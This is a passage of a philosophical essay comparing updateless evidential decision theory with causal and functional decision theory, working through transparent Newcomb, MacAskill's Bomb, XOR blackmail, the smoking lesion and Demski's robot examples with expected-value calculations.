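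Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, thinks this is beside the point for someone who is looking at the money. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he calls the recommendation to take one box "insane". A commenter under his post objects that a causal agent can't face a full box if the predictor is perfect, so one can't say that she does better there. Schwarz answers that he had fallible predictors in mind, which make the situation possible, if rare. Another reader relays the argument that the person in the story may be hypothetical, and that her own choice determines whether she is. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

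He also questions how Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "would". Suppose the large box is empty and the agent asks what would happen if she took only that box. In ordinary English, the answer is that she would get an empty box, but on their account she would probably get a million. Updateless EDT avoids this dispute because it uses conditional probabilities under a prior and makes no claim about what would happen if she now acted differently. It still has the oddity he points to, because the agent judges the policy of taking both boxes when the large one is full almost entirely by worlds in which the large box is empty and she never does so.

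### The simulation reply

*CDT=EDT=UDT* gives a different answer, in which the agent can update and still take one box. Suppose the predictor runs a perfect simulation of her in front of two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the predictor fills the real large box, and otherwise it leaves it empty. The simulated agent can see a full box and take both, so the division by zero disappears. Seeing the million also no longer proves that the million is there.

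Suppose she cares about what the real person ends up with. If she takes both boxes, she must be the simulation, and the real person will find the large box empty and leave with $1,000. If she takes one, the real person gets $1,000,000. So an evidential agent who updates, but allows that she may be simulated, takes one box. A causal agent who gives probability s to being the simulation also takes one box if s is above 0.1%, because doing so gains the real person $999,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she isn't.

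Demski at first thought that both kinds of agent would match an early version of updateless decision theory in general, if each suitably divided her probability between being the simulation and being the real person. He later accepted Dai's correction that the match is not exact, because the updateless agent coordinates better with her copies.

As in counterfactual mugging, the reply fails if the predictor doesn't need a conscious simulation. It also assumes that she cares about the real person's money. If she cares only about what happens to whoever is now looking at the box, she will take both, because her choice doesn't matter to her if she is the simulation and taking both gets her $1,000 more if she is real. Updateless EDT cannot represent this preference, because its utility function assigns a number to each whole world, and a description of the world doesn't say which of the two people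 in it she is.

### Bomb

In transparent Newcomb, an agent who follows the best policy gives up $1,000 and still leaves rich. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presents a case in which an agent who follows the best policy burns to death. MacAskill directed the case at functional decision theory, but it applies equally to updateless EDT.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that is certain to kill her slowly if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to predict her choice, and put a bomb in Left if and only if it predicted that she would take Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it predicted Right. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so her choice cannot affect her reputation or any later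 dealings.

Say that burning to death is as bad for her as losing D dollars. Her policies differ in what she does on seeing the bomb, and if there is no bomb, she takes Left for nothing. Their values are

V(Left) = −10⁻²⁴ × D

V(Right) = −(1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100

The second is almost exactly −$100. If D is a trillion dollars, the first is minus a trillionth of a dollar. Left is the better policy unless she thinks death is worse than losing about $10²⁶, so under updateless EDT she takes Left even though she sees the bomb. An agent who updates, whether causal or evidential, pays the $100.

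MacAskill concludes that the theory violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who knows what state the world is in and what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her the most utility. She has no uncertainty left for a theory of expected utility to deal with. If nobody should ever be completely certain of an empirical fact, he thinks a similar principle for near-certainty would do as well. He finds the theory's recommendation much worse than anything EDT or CDT recommends.

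A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw a bomb, the calculation above is right. If she saw no bomb, she would have taken Left, so a bomb in the real box means that the predictor has made its one mistake in a trillion trillion. The real agent's response to a bomb then has no effect on whether there is one. In those rare cases she loses $100 by taking Right and D by taking Left, so under updateless EDT she takes Right. The objection therefore works only if the predictor tested her reaction to seeing a bomb.

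Replying to MacAskill, Demski says Left is the best choice according to the same probabilities that define the problem. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a way of reliably getting agents into it, and should judge the agents by how they fare in that whole process. In Bomb, almost every agent who would take Right sees a bomb and pays $100, while almost every agent who would take Left pays nothing. Demski admits that this changes the problem in a sense, because MacAskill describes it from the standpoint of someone who has already seen the bomb. But he argues that MacAskill brings the other possible outcomes into the description anyway by including the predictor's error rate.

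MacAskill had seen this criterion in a comment on his draft and did not find it compelling. His counterexample was a person who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus but learned by tasting them that she prefers hummus. Judged by her prior, he says, she should choose avocado. As Demski explains, this is a misreading, because the case works like the umbrella example and the policy of choosing whichever sandwich she turns out to like has the highest value under her prior.

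Other defenders compare the agent who finds the bomb to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost, since losing doesn't make the bet irrational. The comparison seems to me only partly right. The gambler can't withdraw her stake once the dice fall, but the agent in Bomb can still avoid burning by paying $100. Saying that she has in effect already placed her bet amounts to saying that her policy binds her, which MacAskill denies.

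A more practical reply is that anyone who saw the bomb should doubt the story about the predictor. Suppose her prior gives probability d to a fraud who plants a bomb whatever he expects her to do. Taking Left is then worth about −d × D, and with D at a trillion dollars she should take Right if d is above one in ten billion. No realistic prior would put the chance of fraud lower than that, so a realistic updateless agent would pay the $100. This supports MacAskill's verdict, but for a reason he excluded by stipulating that she knows the error rate. An updateless agent whose prior contains that error rate and no frauds would still take Left.

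The simulation reply has the odd result that a causal agent's expectation about her own choice is self-fulfilling. If she expects to take Left on seeing the bomb, then almost no one but the simulation ever sees it. She is therefore nearly sure that she is simulated, and she takes Left to spare the real person. If she expects to take Right, the simulation and the real person both see the bomb. She then thinks it about as likely as not that she is real, and she takes Right to avoid burning. An updateless agent compares the two policies directly and takes Left, which illustrates the better coordination that Dai had in mind.

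### Which agents do better

MacAskill suggests evaluating acts and dispositions separately, so that the disposition to take Left could be best even if taking Left is the wrong act. He thinks this captures what is attractive in functional decision theory. Defenders of functional decision theory would answer that a theory of choice should recommend the acts that the best disposition produces, and they usually support this by saying that agents who follow their theory end up better off.

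Schwarz points out that the result depends on how the agents are compared. If two agents face the same situation, however it came about, the one who takes both boxes gets $1,000 more whenever the large box is full. If the comparison also counts which situations the agents get into, the one-boxer does far better. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should use the second comparison, but he doesn't think it tests which decision is right.

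In Schwarz's own example, a blackmailer can ruin a person unless she pays $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay and rarely approaches anyone else. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay, and that her policy's effect on whether she would have been blackmailed is irrelevant now. Under updateless EDT she also pays, unless the blackmailer is almost never wrong. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer approaches payers with probability r and refusers with probability 1 − r. A policy of paying is then worth −r × $1, and a policy of refusing is worth −(1 − r) × $1,000,000. With r at 99%, that is −$0.99 against −$10,000, so she pays. She refuses only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million cases. Schwarz admits that he can't prove from neutral premises that she should pay even then.

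He also argues that one-boxers don't always end up richer, even on the wider comparison. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in an opaque box if it has found that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and otherwise leaves the box empty. A transparent box holds $1,000, and everyone who faces this demon takes both boxes. People who would two-box in Newcomb's problem leave with $1,001,000, and those who would one-box leave with $1,000. Schwarz sees no more reason to call this demon unfair than to call Newcomb's predictor unfair.

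An updateless agent can include both demons in one prior. If each is 99% accurate, and the second tests what she would do in transparent Newcomb on seeing the large box full, she should take one box there only if she thinks the first demon is at least slightly more likely than the second. As with No-mega in the previous section, this does not refute the theory, but it makes the claim that a rational agent takes one box partly a claim about which demons exist. A commenter argued that in everyday life people often trust those they judge trustworthy, which resembles Newcomb's problem, whereas nobody punishes one-boxers. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so explaining trustworthy behaviour may not require a special decision theory.

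In another of his cases, Procreation, the observation is the agent's own existence. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and reasoned the same way, and he would rather live miserably than never have lived. Suppose he values a happy life at 100, a miserable one at 20 and never living at 0, and that his father's decision matches his own policy with probability 0.9. From a prior in which his existence is uncertain, the policy of having children is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the policy of not having them is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. He therefore has children and is miserable, although he knows that he exists and could have been happy without children.

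This result depends on the prior more than the result in Bomb does. If he judges from the beliefs he held when he adopted the theory, he is already certain that he exists. Both policies then leave him alive, and he remains childless because he is happier that way. He chooses to have children and be miserable only if he judges from a prior that doesn't assume he exists, such as an ignorance prior.

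## XOR blackmail and paying for good news

In transparent Newcomb, an agent's policy affects whether she finds a million dollars. In XOR blackmail, it affects whether she receives a letter about a misfortune, but not whether the misfortune happens. The problem began as an objection to ordinary EDT. In *Exploiting EDT*, Fallenstein (2014) was dissatisfied with the usual example of the smoker and the gene, because an artificial agent would know its own utility function and could use the tickle defence. Fallenstein and Nate Soares came up with a case where self-knowledge doesn't help the agent.

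In their case, an artificial agent has grown rich by trading shares. Rumours are circulating about the head of a company it has invested in, and it gives a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known to be honest has the agent's source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond to a message. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and then sends the agent a message in just two situations:

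- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay $100 million on receiving the message
- there is a scandal, and the agent will not pay

The message explains this procedure and asks for the $100 million without revealing which situation has occurred. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls this evidential blackmail.

Yudkowsky and Soares retell it with smaller sums. A woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor learns whether the rumour is true, and writes to her if and only if either the rumour is false and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the rumour is true and she won't. "XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of two statements is true. In an entry called *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The letter contains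 no threat, since its author did not put the termites there and does not offer to remove them.

### Why an evidential agent who updates will pay

Once the letter has arrived, the woman knows that one of the two situations holds. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000. If she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. Under ordinary EDT, she therefore pays. The trading agent compares a loss of $100 million with a loss of $150 million and also pays.

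The researcher can foresee this and send the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. As Yudkowsky notes, the predictor in the termite version can check which buildings are sound and write to every evidential owner who has $1,000 to spare. Each letter will be true because the building is sound and the owner pays.

The tickle defence doesn't help her. Demski tried it in a comment on Fallenstein's post. An agent that knows it is the paying type can infer that the researcher predicted payment. When it supposes that it refuses, it could hold that prediction fixed. Refusing would then be no evidence of a scandal, so it would refuse. Demski found this implausible, because an agent that supposes it refuses will probably also suppose that the researcher foresaw the refusal. Yudkowsky and Soares add that ratification, Jeffrey's requirement that an act should still look best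 to an agent who is sure she will do it, doesn't help either, because paying meets it. They think an evidential agent will refuse only if her probability of paying is zero, because paying then has no expected utility to compare with that of refusing.

Paying in the original version depends on a very accurate predictor. Suppose the researcher errs 1% of the time, whatever the agent's policy and whether or not there is a scandal. If an agent receives the message and refuses, either there is a scandal or the researcher mistook the agent for a payer. Because scandals are so rare, the probability of a scandal in this case is only 28%. Refusing therefore costs $43 million on average, while paying costs $100 million, so even an agent that follows ordinary EDT refuses. It pays only if the researcher errs less than about once in 500 cases. In the termite version, the demand is small compared with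 the damage, so the predictor can be much less accurate. If termites are 1% likely, an owner who follows EDT pays anyone who predicts her correctly more than about 51% of the time.

### What each policy is worth

Under updateless EDT, the trading agent rates two policies from its prior, before any message. It supposes that the chance of a scandal is 0.4% under both. With a perfect predictor, there are four cases:

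| | Policy: pay if the message comes | Policy: refuse if it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Scandal (0.4%) | no message, loses $150 million | message, loses $150 million |
| No scandal (99.6%) | message, loses $100 million | no message, loses nothing |

The values are:

V(pay) = 0.004 × (−$150 million) + 0.996 × (−$100 million) = −$100.2 million

V(refuse) = 0.004 × (−$150 million) + 0.996 × $0 = −$0.6 million

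So it refuses, even after receiving the message. If termites are 1% likely, a policy of paying has an expected value of −$10,990 for the homeowner and a policy of refusing has an expected value of −$10,000, so she refuses too.

Both policies include the same $0.6 million for scandals, because nothing the agent does makes a scandal more or less likely. The policy determines only when the message comes. Soares describes the choice this way in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a set of replies to a correspondent from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Fallenstein wrote their paper. Letter and termites can combine in four ways, and a perfect predictor leaves two of them possible under each policy. If the woman's policy is to pay, she gets either a letter and no termites or termites and no letter. If her policy is to refuse, she gets either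 both or neither. All she gets by paying is that letters arrive only when her house has no termites.

By this standard, the agent that updates goes wrong because it considers only the cases with a message, where paying loses $100 million and refusing loses $150 million. It ignores that the message is 249 times as likely under a policy of paying. It also ignores the cases without a message, where a payer is certain to have a scandal and a refuser has none.

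These values depend on conditioning on what the agent would do if it received the message, whether or not it actually receives it. An agent that uses Garrabrant's method, which keeps the probability of each observation fixed, pays, as it would if it updated. The material conditional gives a worse result in the termite version than in the original. When the probability of termites is 1%, it favors paying no matter how likely the woman thinks she is to pay. Conditioning on the policy of refusing rules out the worlds where she receives a letter and pays. None of those worlds have termites, so the policy looks like evidence that her house has them.

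Evidential agents can foresee the same problem. Demski pointed out that if the trading agent heard of the scheme in advance, it would block the researcher's calls and send the emails to its spam folder. By the figures above, it would give up as much as $99.6 million to do so. Fallenstein agreed, and compared the trading agent to a causal agent that, on its way to Newcomb's problem, pays for a potion to make itself unable to lift more than one box.

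A policy of refusing to pay prevents the harm in ordinary blackmail but not in XOR blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein also describe an ordinary case, in which a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million, and releases it only when sure that the agent will pay. The policy of refusing keeps the virus from being released, so it is worth $0, while the policy of paying is worth −$100 million. Once the virus is out, causal and evidential agents that update both pay. In XOR blackmail, the causal agent refuses because paying has no effect on the termites.

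Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory also recommends refusing, but it differs from causal decision theory on what would have happened if she had paid. Suppose a woman with termites has refused. A causal agent would say that if she had paid, she would still have had the letter and the termites and would be $1,000 poorer, which implies that an infallible predictor made a mistake. A functional agent would say that the letter would not have come. Updateless EDT doesn't need to settle this question, because it compares policies by their conditional expected utility.

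### The case for paying once the letter has come

A defender of EDT can point out that the woman holding the letter is not choosing a policy for all homeowners. If the predictor is perfect, every payer who holds such a letter has a sound house, and every refuser who holds one has termites. The payers have lost $1,000 and the refusers $1,000,000, so she would much rather be among the payers. One-boxers argue the same way about Newcomb's problem.

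The argument looks different for a whole population. Suppose 1,000 people own houses and 10 of the houses have termites. If all the owners would pay, the 990 without termites receive letters and send $1,000 each, while the 10 with termites receive no letter. Together they lose $10,990,000. If all of them would refuse, the 10 with termites receive letters and nobody pays, so they lose $10,000,000. The same 10 houses have termites either way. Payers who receive letters do well because, under their policy, letters go only to owners of sound houses. Refusers benefit somewhat from their letters, which Yudkowsky describes as a valuable free warning.

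Updateless EDT accepts every probability that the defender of paying uses. It agrees that someone who gets the letter and refuses to pay has termites, and that she should pay if she judges from her beliefs after reading it, but it denies that she should judge from those beliefs. So a defender who thinks that only present beliefs count has no reason to change her mind. She can consistently pay here, take both boxes in transparent Newcomb and refuse to give Nesov's predictor $100. But she can't say that her view makes people richer in general, because it makes them poorer in this problem.

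The choice of prior matters here too. If the woman adopts updateless EDT after opening the letter and uses her beliefs at that moment as her prior, the letter is certain under every policy. Paying then has a value of −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, so she pays. She refuses if her prior dates from before the letter, or if it is an ignorance prior that makes termites independent of her policy. Judging from an early prior can mean burning to death in Bomb, but here it leads to nothing a causal agent would find foolish, since keeping the $1,000 leaves her better off whether or not she has termites.

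Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge that evidential agents manage the news, but they offer a case with no exotic predictor. John's captors have tossed a fair coin, and they will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light that matches the coin 90% of the time, green for heads and red for tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always decides the same way on seeing red. He now sees a red light.

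If John never pays, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he always pays, he has rigged some of the red lights, so red is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein then put the chance of torture at about 87%, in a version where the lights differ in brightness so that no two of his experiences are alike. (Without that change, an agent with certain views about uncertainty over where one is in time would not pay.) If John follows evidential decision theory, he therefore pays, although the coin has already landed and payers are tortured as often as non-payers. Isaacs and Levinstein compare him to a migraine sufferer who pays a company to add false warnings to its true ones, so that each warning will be less alarming.

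From a prior fixed before the first light, the chance of torture is 50% whether or not John's policy is to pay. Paying costs him $1.09 on average, because he pays twice if the first light is red and once if only the second is. So under updateless EDT he keeps his money.

### How much correlation would reverse the verdict

The case for refusing assumes that, under the prior, the bad event is equally likely whichever policy the agent has. Updateless EDT does not guarantee this. It conditions on the policy, so if refusers are more prone to scandals or termites than payers are, refusing counts as bad news before any letter arrives. Let L be the loss from the bad event and c the sum demanded. Let p be the probability of the event given a policy of paying, and r its probability given a policy of refusing. With a perfect predictor,

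V(pay) = −p × L − (1 − p) × c

V(refuse) = −r × L

so the agent should pay if r − p is greater than (1 − p) × c/L.

In the original version, c/L is two thirds. If payers have a 0.4% chance of a scandal, refusers would need a chance above 66.8% for paying to be the better policy. Even if payers never had scandals, the threshold would be 66.7%. The agent also thinks that scandals are 0.4% likely overall, so it could believe refusers' chance is that high only if it gave refusing a prior probability of 0.6% or less, which means it would already be almost sure that it would pay.

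The termite version is far more fragile, because the damage is a thousand times the demand. If 1,000 in every 100,000 payers have termites, paying is the better policy if more than 1,099 in every 100,000 refusers do. A survey would need more than 150,000 homeowners of each kind to reliably detect that gap of just under 0.1 percentage points, so the woman could hardly rule it out from experience. Such a gap might exist if, for example, the temperament that makes people refuse also makes them neglect their houses. She would then pay the $1,000 under updateless EDT, although paying does nothing about termites. A causal agent would still refuse.

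## Correlations between the policy and facts it does not influence

Evaluating whole policies from the prior doesn't stop an agent from managing the news when the policy is evidence about something she can't influence. For example, a homeowner might adopt a policy of paying a blackmailer because people who refuse have termites slightly more often, even though her policy has no effect on whether she has termites. In the smoking lesion problem, the theory may recommend either smoking or abstaining, depending on how the lesion affects the agent.

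### The smoking lesion with policies

In examples like Lewis's, one gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. The Alignment Forum entry *Smoking Lesion* replaces the gene with a lesion and adds that smoking and cancer are uncorrelated given whether the lesion is present. It calls the problem needlessly confusing, and readers do have to ignore the fact that real cigarettes cause cancer.

Suppose half of all people have the lesion, everyone with the lesion gets cancer, and nobody else does. Of those with the lesion, 80% feel an urge to smoke, and so do 20% of the others. If people smoke exactly when they feel the urge, 80% of smokers get cancer and 20% of non-smokers do. Smoking is worth 1 to someone with the urge and −1 to someone without it, and cancer is worth −10.

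Suppose first that the lesion produces the urge and does nothing else to the agent's choices. The urge is then an observation, and her policy says what to do with or without it:

| Policy | Average from smoking | Average from cancer | V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoke only with the urge | 0.5 | −5 | −4.5 |
| never smoke | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| always smoke | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| smoke only without the urge | −0.5 | −5 | −5.5 |

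The lesion affects whether she feels the urge to smoke but not what she would do about it, so her chance of cancer is 50% under every policy. Under updateless EDT, she therefore smokes when she feels the urge.

Now suppose that the lesion also affects how people decide. Half of all people would smoke on feeling the urge and the other half never would, but 55% of people with the lesion have the smoking policy, compared with 45% of those without it. Her chance of cancer is then 55% given the smoking policy and 45% given the policy of never smoking. The chance of an urge given the smoking policy is 0.53, so that policy is worth 0.53 − 5.5 = −4.97, while never smoking is worth −4.5. She therefore abstains, although abstaining doesn't affect whether she has the lesion. With these utilities, she abstains whenever the gap in cancer rates exceeds about five percentage points.

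Demski argues in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* that the classic smoking lesion problem is ill-posed. In the problem, people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, but evidential agents who know about the problem don't smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. Similarly, two people who follow updateless EDT with the same prior and utilities will choose the same policy, whether or not they have the lesion. The lesion could make a difference only by changing the prior or the utilities, causing mistakes in the calculation, or making people decide by some other method. An agent who was sure that none of this had happened to her would not treat her policy as evidence of the lesion.

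She shouldn't ignore the statistics just because they come from people who decide differently, since nearly everything she knows about medicine comes from data on such people. The statistics apply to her if whatever links the policy to cancer in those people also does so in her, and a human being can rarely rule that out.

### The tickle defence, restated

*Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) treats the tickle defence as a way of conditioning on a confounder, a variable that makes two things correlated even though neither influences the other. An updateless agent can't use the defence in this form, because she doesn't condition on her urge before choosing.

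She can use it in another form. Her policy takes the urge as an input, so choosing the policy of smoking when she feels the urge is not evidence that she will feel it. This is why the cancer column in the table is constant. Conditions (a) and (b) from the section on choosing policies hold, so she does what she would have done after updating on the urge.

The new form has an advantage in Newcomb's problem, where the original defence leads an evidential agent to take both boxes. The forecast in that problem depends on her policy, and she observes nothing beforehand that explains the correlation. An agent who follows updateless EDT can therefore take one box and also smoke when she has the urge.

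The restated defence works only if the agent conditions on a policy in the right way. Suppose she is 80% sure that she smokes when she has the urge, and certain that she doesn't otherwise. If she reads "I never smoke" as a material conditional, she rules out the worlds where she feels the urge and smokes. In the remaining worlds, her chance of having the urge is one in six and her chance of cancer is 30%, so the expected utility of never smoking is −3. The same method gives about −4.2 for smoking when she has the urge, so she abstains. Conditioning instead on what she would do if she had the urge avoids this result, provided that her prior treats that disposition as independent of the lesion.

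It also requires the lesion to influence smoking only through the urge. If the lesion affects the policy directly, no input to the policy accounts for the correlation. She could still remove the correlation by evaluating each policy separately for people with and without the lesion, then averaging the two results using the prior weights. With the lesion, the smoking policy is worth −9.2 and never smoking is worth −10. Without it, they are worth 0.2 and 0. The averages are −4.5 and −5, so she smokes.

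If an agent who holds the lesion fixed while comparing policies did the same with the forecast in Newcomb's problem, she would take both boxes. To smoke and take one box, she has to hold the lesion fixed and let the forecast vary, and she can justify that only by saying that her policy influences the forecast but not the lesion. Vassend remarks that when evidential agents condition on confounders, they are in effect imitating CDT. The tickle defence therefore still works for policies if the lesion affects only what she feels. If it affects how she decides, she needs causal knowledge, which EDT was supposed to do without.

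### Robots that don't know what they like

Demski suspected that the right updateless view could handle every case that seemed to need causal reasoning. To test this, he looked for the strongest version of the argument for CDT over EDT. XOR blackmail had seemed to him the main argument, but updateless EDT handles it. A better argument would need an agent that lacks some knowledge about itself and can't recover it by going back to an earlier prior.

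His agents are robots with two parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs, and the other rates acts using those beliefs and the robot's utility function. The first part has no access to the utility function or to the second part's workings, so the robot can learn what it likes only from what it does. Half the robots are smoke-lovers, who value smoking at 10, and the other half value it at −1. All of them value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys all the smoke-lovers, whether they smoke or not, and leaves the others alone.

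A causal smoke-lover smokes, because it gains 10 whatever the hunter does. An evidential smoke-lover treats smoking as evidence that it is on the list. Demski assumes that every robot explores, smoking now and then at random. If smoke-lovers smoked only as often as the others, smoking would not be evidence of being on the list, and they would all want to smoke. If they smoked freely, smoking would mean almost certain destruction, and they would stop. They settle at a rate in between, where the evidence of destruction just cancels the gain from smoking. One commenter's general formula implies that, with equal numbers of smoke-lovers and other robots, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the others. If exploration makes the others smoke 1% of the time, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time. They miss most of the pleasure of smoking, and the hunter destroys them anyway.

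According to Demski, choosing a policy rather than an action makes no difference here. The robot observes nothing before it acts, so it has no earlier, less informed position from which to judge.

A commenter attributed the problem to an inconsistency in the calculation. A smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is the other kind of robot, but still values smoking at 10 in that case. If it used the utilities that each kind would really have, both kinds would do the same calculation and make the same choice, so the choice would give them no evidence about which kind they are. If half the robots are of each kind, the expected utility is then −45.5 for smoking and −50 for not smoking. All the robots smoke, and those that are not smoke-lovers each lose 1 unit of utility by doing so.

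Another commenter suggested letting the robots choose a policy that could consult their real utility function, and expected that both kinds might turn themselves into causal agents. Demski answered that the robots who dislike smoking would object. Since they don't know what they like, they would worry that a causal successor might love smoking, and would rather make the successor dislike it. Doing that would reveal which kind of robot they were. The commenter agreed.

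The same kind of ignorance can also make CDT fail. In a version from the comments, robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 and then makes it so ill that it loses 100, unless the hunter destroys it first. So smoking has utility 10 for a smoke-lover that is destroyed and −90 for one that survives. For the other robots it has utility −100. A causal smoke-lover that thinks it is equally likely to be either kind gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 for smoking and abstains. An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so if it smokes the hunter will destroy it, and smoking has utility 10. It smokes, which is the better act because the hunter does destroy every smoke-lover.

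However, the evidential smoke-lover smokes only if smoke-lovers already smoke more than nine times as often as other robots. If nobody smoked except by exploration, smoking would be no evidence of loving it, and the evidential smoke-lover would also calculate −40 and abstain.

A third commenter thought CDT was right even here, and retold the case with an enchanted sword that is worth 10 to a good person who takes it up but gives an evil person lifelong itching. Someone who is good, but doesn't know it and lives among mostly evil people, seems right to leave the sword alone. If she felt a warm glow at the thought of using it, she could conclude that she was good and take it, but the robots have no such feelings to learn from.

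Demski wanted a rule that uses what an act reveals about the agent without treating the act as a way of changing the agent. He proposed comparing each act with its alternative, using the probabilities that the act suggests for both. In his own example, a robot that expects to smoke thinks it will probably be destroyed either way, so smoking gains it 10. The commenter who devised the case against CDT showed that the rule also fails in that case, because it favours abstaining whenever a robot that abstains would think itself less than 80% likely to be a smoke-lover. Demski conceded the point.

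Demski admits that his robots are badly designed, but he doesn't think their ignorance of their own tastes is unrealistic, since people are often unsure of their own values. The examples don't settle the choice between the theories, because updateless EDT fails in the first and updateless CDT fails in the second. Both fail because they mishandle the robot's guess about its own tastes, though in different ways.

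### The ostrich and the fair coin

Lewis objected that EDT counts ostrich-like behavior as rational. Isaacs and Levinstein don't think that taking one box proves this, since theories with quite different aims also recommend it. Their example is Meacham's cohesive decision theory, under which the agent takes one box because doing so fits a plan she would have made earlier, not because it is good news. Isaacs and Levinstein think their case of John, a prisoner who can pay to make a warning light less informative, isolates what is wrong with EDT.

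John's case is hard for an evidential agent to explain away. The tickle defence doesn't help, because the choice to pay itself spoils the light, and no earlier feeling accounts for the connection. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument also counts against him, since paying doesn't spare anyone torture. The case also works without the memory loss, because Isaacs and Levinstein can replace John's two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike.

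Updateless EDT passes this test when the coin is fair, as the previous section showed, so John's case is an objection to updating on the red light, not to conditional expected utility. But the contrast Isaacs and Levinstein draw with cohesive decision theory holds only for the causal form of that theory. In the evidential form, the agent takes one box because following a one-boxing strategy is evidence of a favorable forecast.

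The ostrich problem returns if the captors choose whom to torture by a certain trait instead of a coin, and the trait is very slightly more common among people whose policy is to refuse. Evaluated from the prior, paying costs John about $1.09 on average. Suppose torture is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Then he should pay under updateless EDT once refusers' probability of having the trait is about one in a million higher than payers', even though paying still does nothing to prevent the torture.

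### Updateless EDT against updateless CDT

Demski uses "updateless CDT" for what a causal agent would choose if asked for a policy as soon as she came into existence. A forecast made before that moment stays fixed, so she takes both boxes, as she does under the causal form of Meacham's theory. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, develops a causal theory for policies that doesn't have this result. In her causal diagram, the agent's policy is a separate node, with arrows to the agent's act and to any forecast of it. Barnett rates a policy by supposing an intervention on that node, which changes whatever is downstream of it and leaves everything else at its prior probability.

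In Newcomb's problem the forecast is downstream of the policy, and so is the money. In XOR blackmail the forecast is downstream but the termites are not, because the predictor only finds out about them. The lesion has an arrow into the policy and none coming out. Barnett's theory and updateless EDT agree unless the prior correlates the policy with something that is not downstream of it:

| Case | Updateless EDT | Barnett's causal theory |
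|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes one box | takes one box |
| The lesion produces only an urge | smokes when she feels it | smokes when she feels it |
| The lesion also makes the smoking policy more common | abstains if the correlation is strong enough | smokes when she feels the urge |
| XOR blackmail, termites equally common under both policies | refuses | refuses |
| XOR blackmail, termites slightly more common among refusers | pays | refuses |

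The best argument for the causal theory comes from the cases where it disagrees with the evidential theory. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people have the lesion. Whether they all smoke when they feel the urge or none of them ever smokes, 500 get cancer, so those who abstain give up a pleasure without reducing the number of cancers.

A defender of updateless EDT can answer as one-boxers do, by comparing average outcomes. In a population where the lesion affects how people decide, abstainers average −4.5 and those with the smoking policy −4.97, so anyone would rather be an abstainer. One-boxers who accept this argument in Newcomb's problem need a reason to reject it here. The obvious reason is that giving everybody the one-boxing policy would make everybody rich, whereas giving everybody the abstaining policy would not change the cancer rate. But giving everybody a policy is an intervention, so an agent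 who relies on this reason has accepted the causal theory.

Vassend offers a different argument for causal reasoning. Suppose someone without technical skills owns a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes, and there is no repair shop nearby. She should leave it alone, because tinkering would lower the chance that it works and leaving it alone would not change that chance. Under EDT these two claims can't both be true, because the overall probability that the computer works is a weighted average of its probabilities given each option. If tinkering lowers the probability, leaving the computer alone must raise it. For example, if the computer works with probability 90% overall and 50% given that she tinkers, and she is 10% likely to tinker, then it works with probability about 94% given that she leaves it alone.

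Updateless EDT also has this feature, because the expected utility of the prior is the average of V(π) over all policies, weighted by their probabilities. The theory still gives the right verdict, and she leaves the computer alone. Vassend answers that a theory should also give the right reasons, and that people often have to decide by such reasoning when they have no precise probabilities. This objection is weaker than the smoking lesion, since the agent loses nothing by it.

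The case for updateless EDT is that the causal theory needs a causal diagram, and it isn't always clear how to draw one. The version of Newcomb's problem that Barnett quotes doesn't specify how the psychologist makes his forecast, and it suggests that he might know of a gene that predetermines the choice. If he tests for the gene, the policy doesn't influence the forecast, just as it doesn't influence cancer in the smoking lesion problem. An agent who followed Barnett's theory strictly would then take both boxes, and nearly always leave with $1,000. An agent who follows updateless EDT needs to know only how often the forecast matches the policy, and takes one box whether or not the policy influences the forecast. Many one-boxers would want to take one box however the psychologist made his forecast, which gives them a reason to prefer the evidential theory, but they then have to explain why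 they would smoke in the smoking lesion problem.

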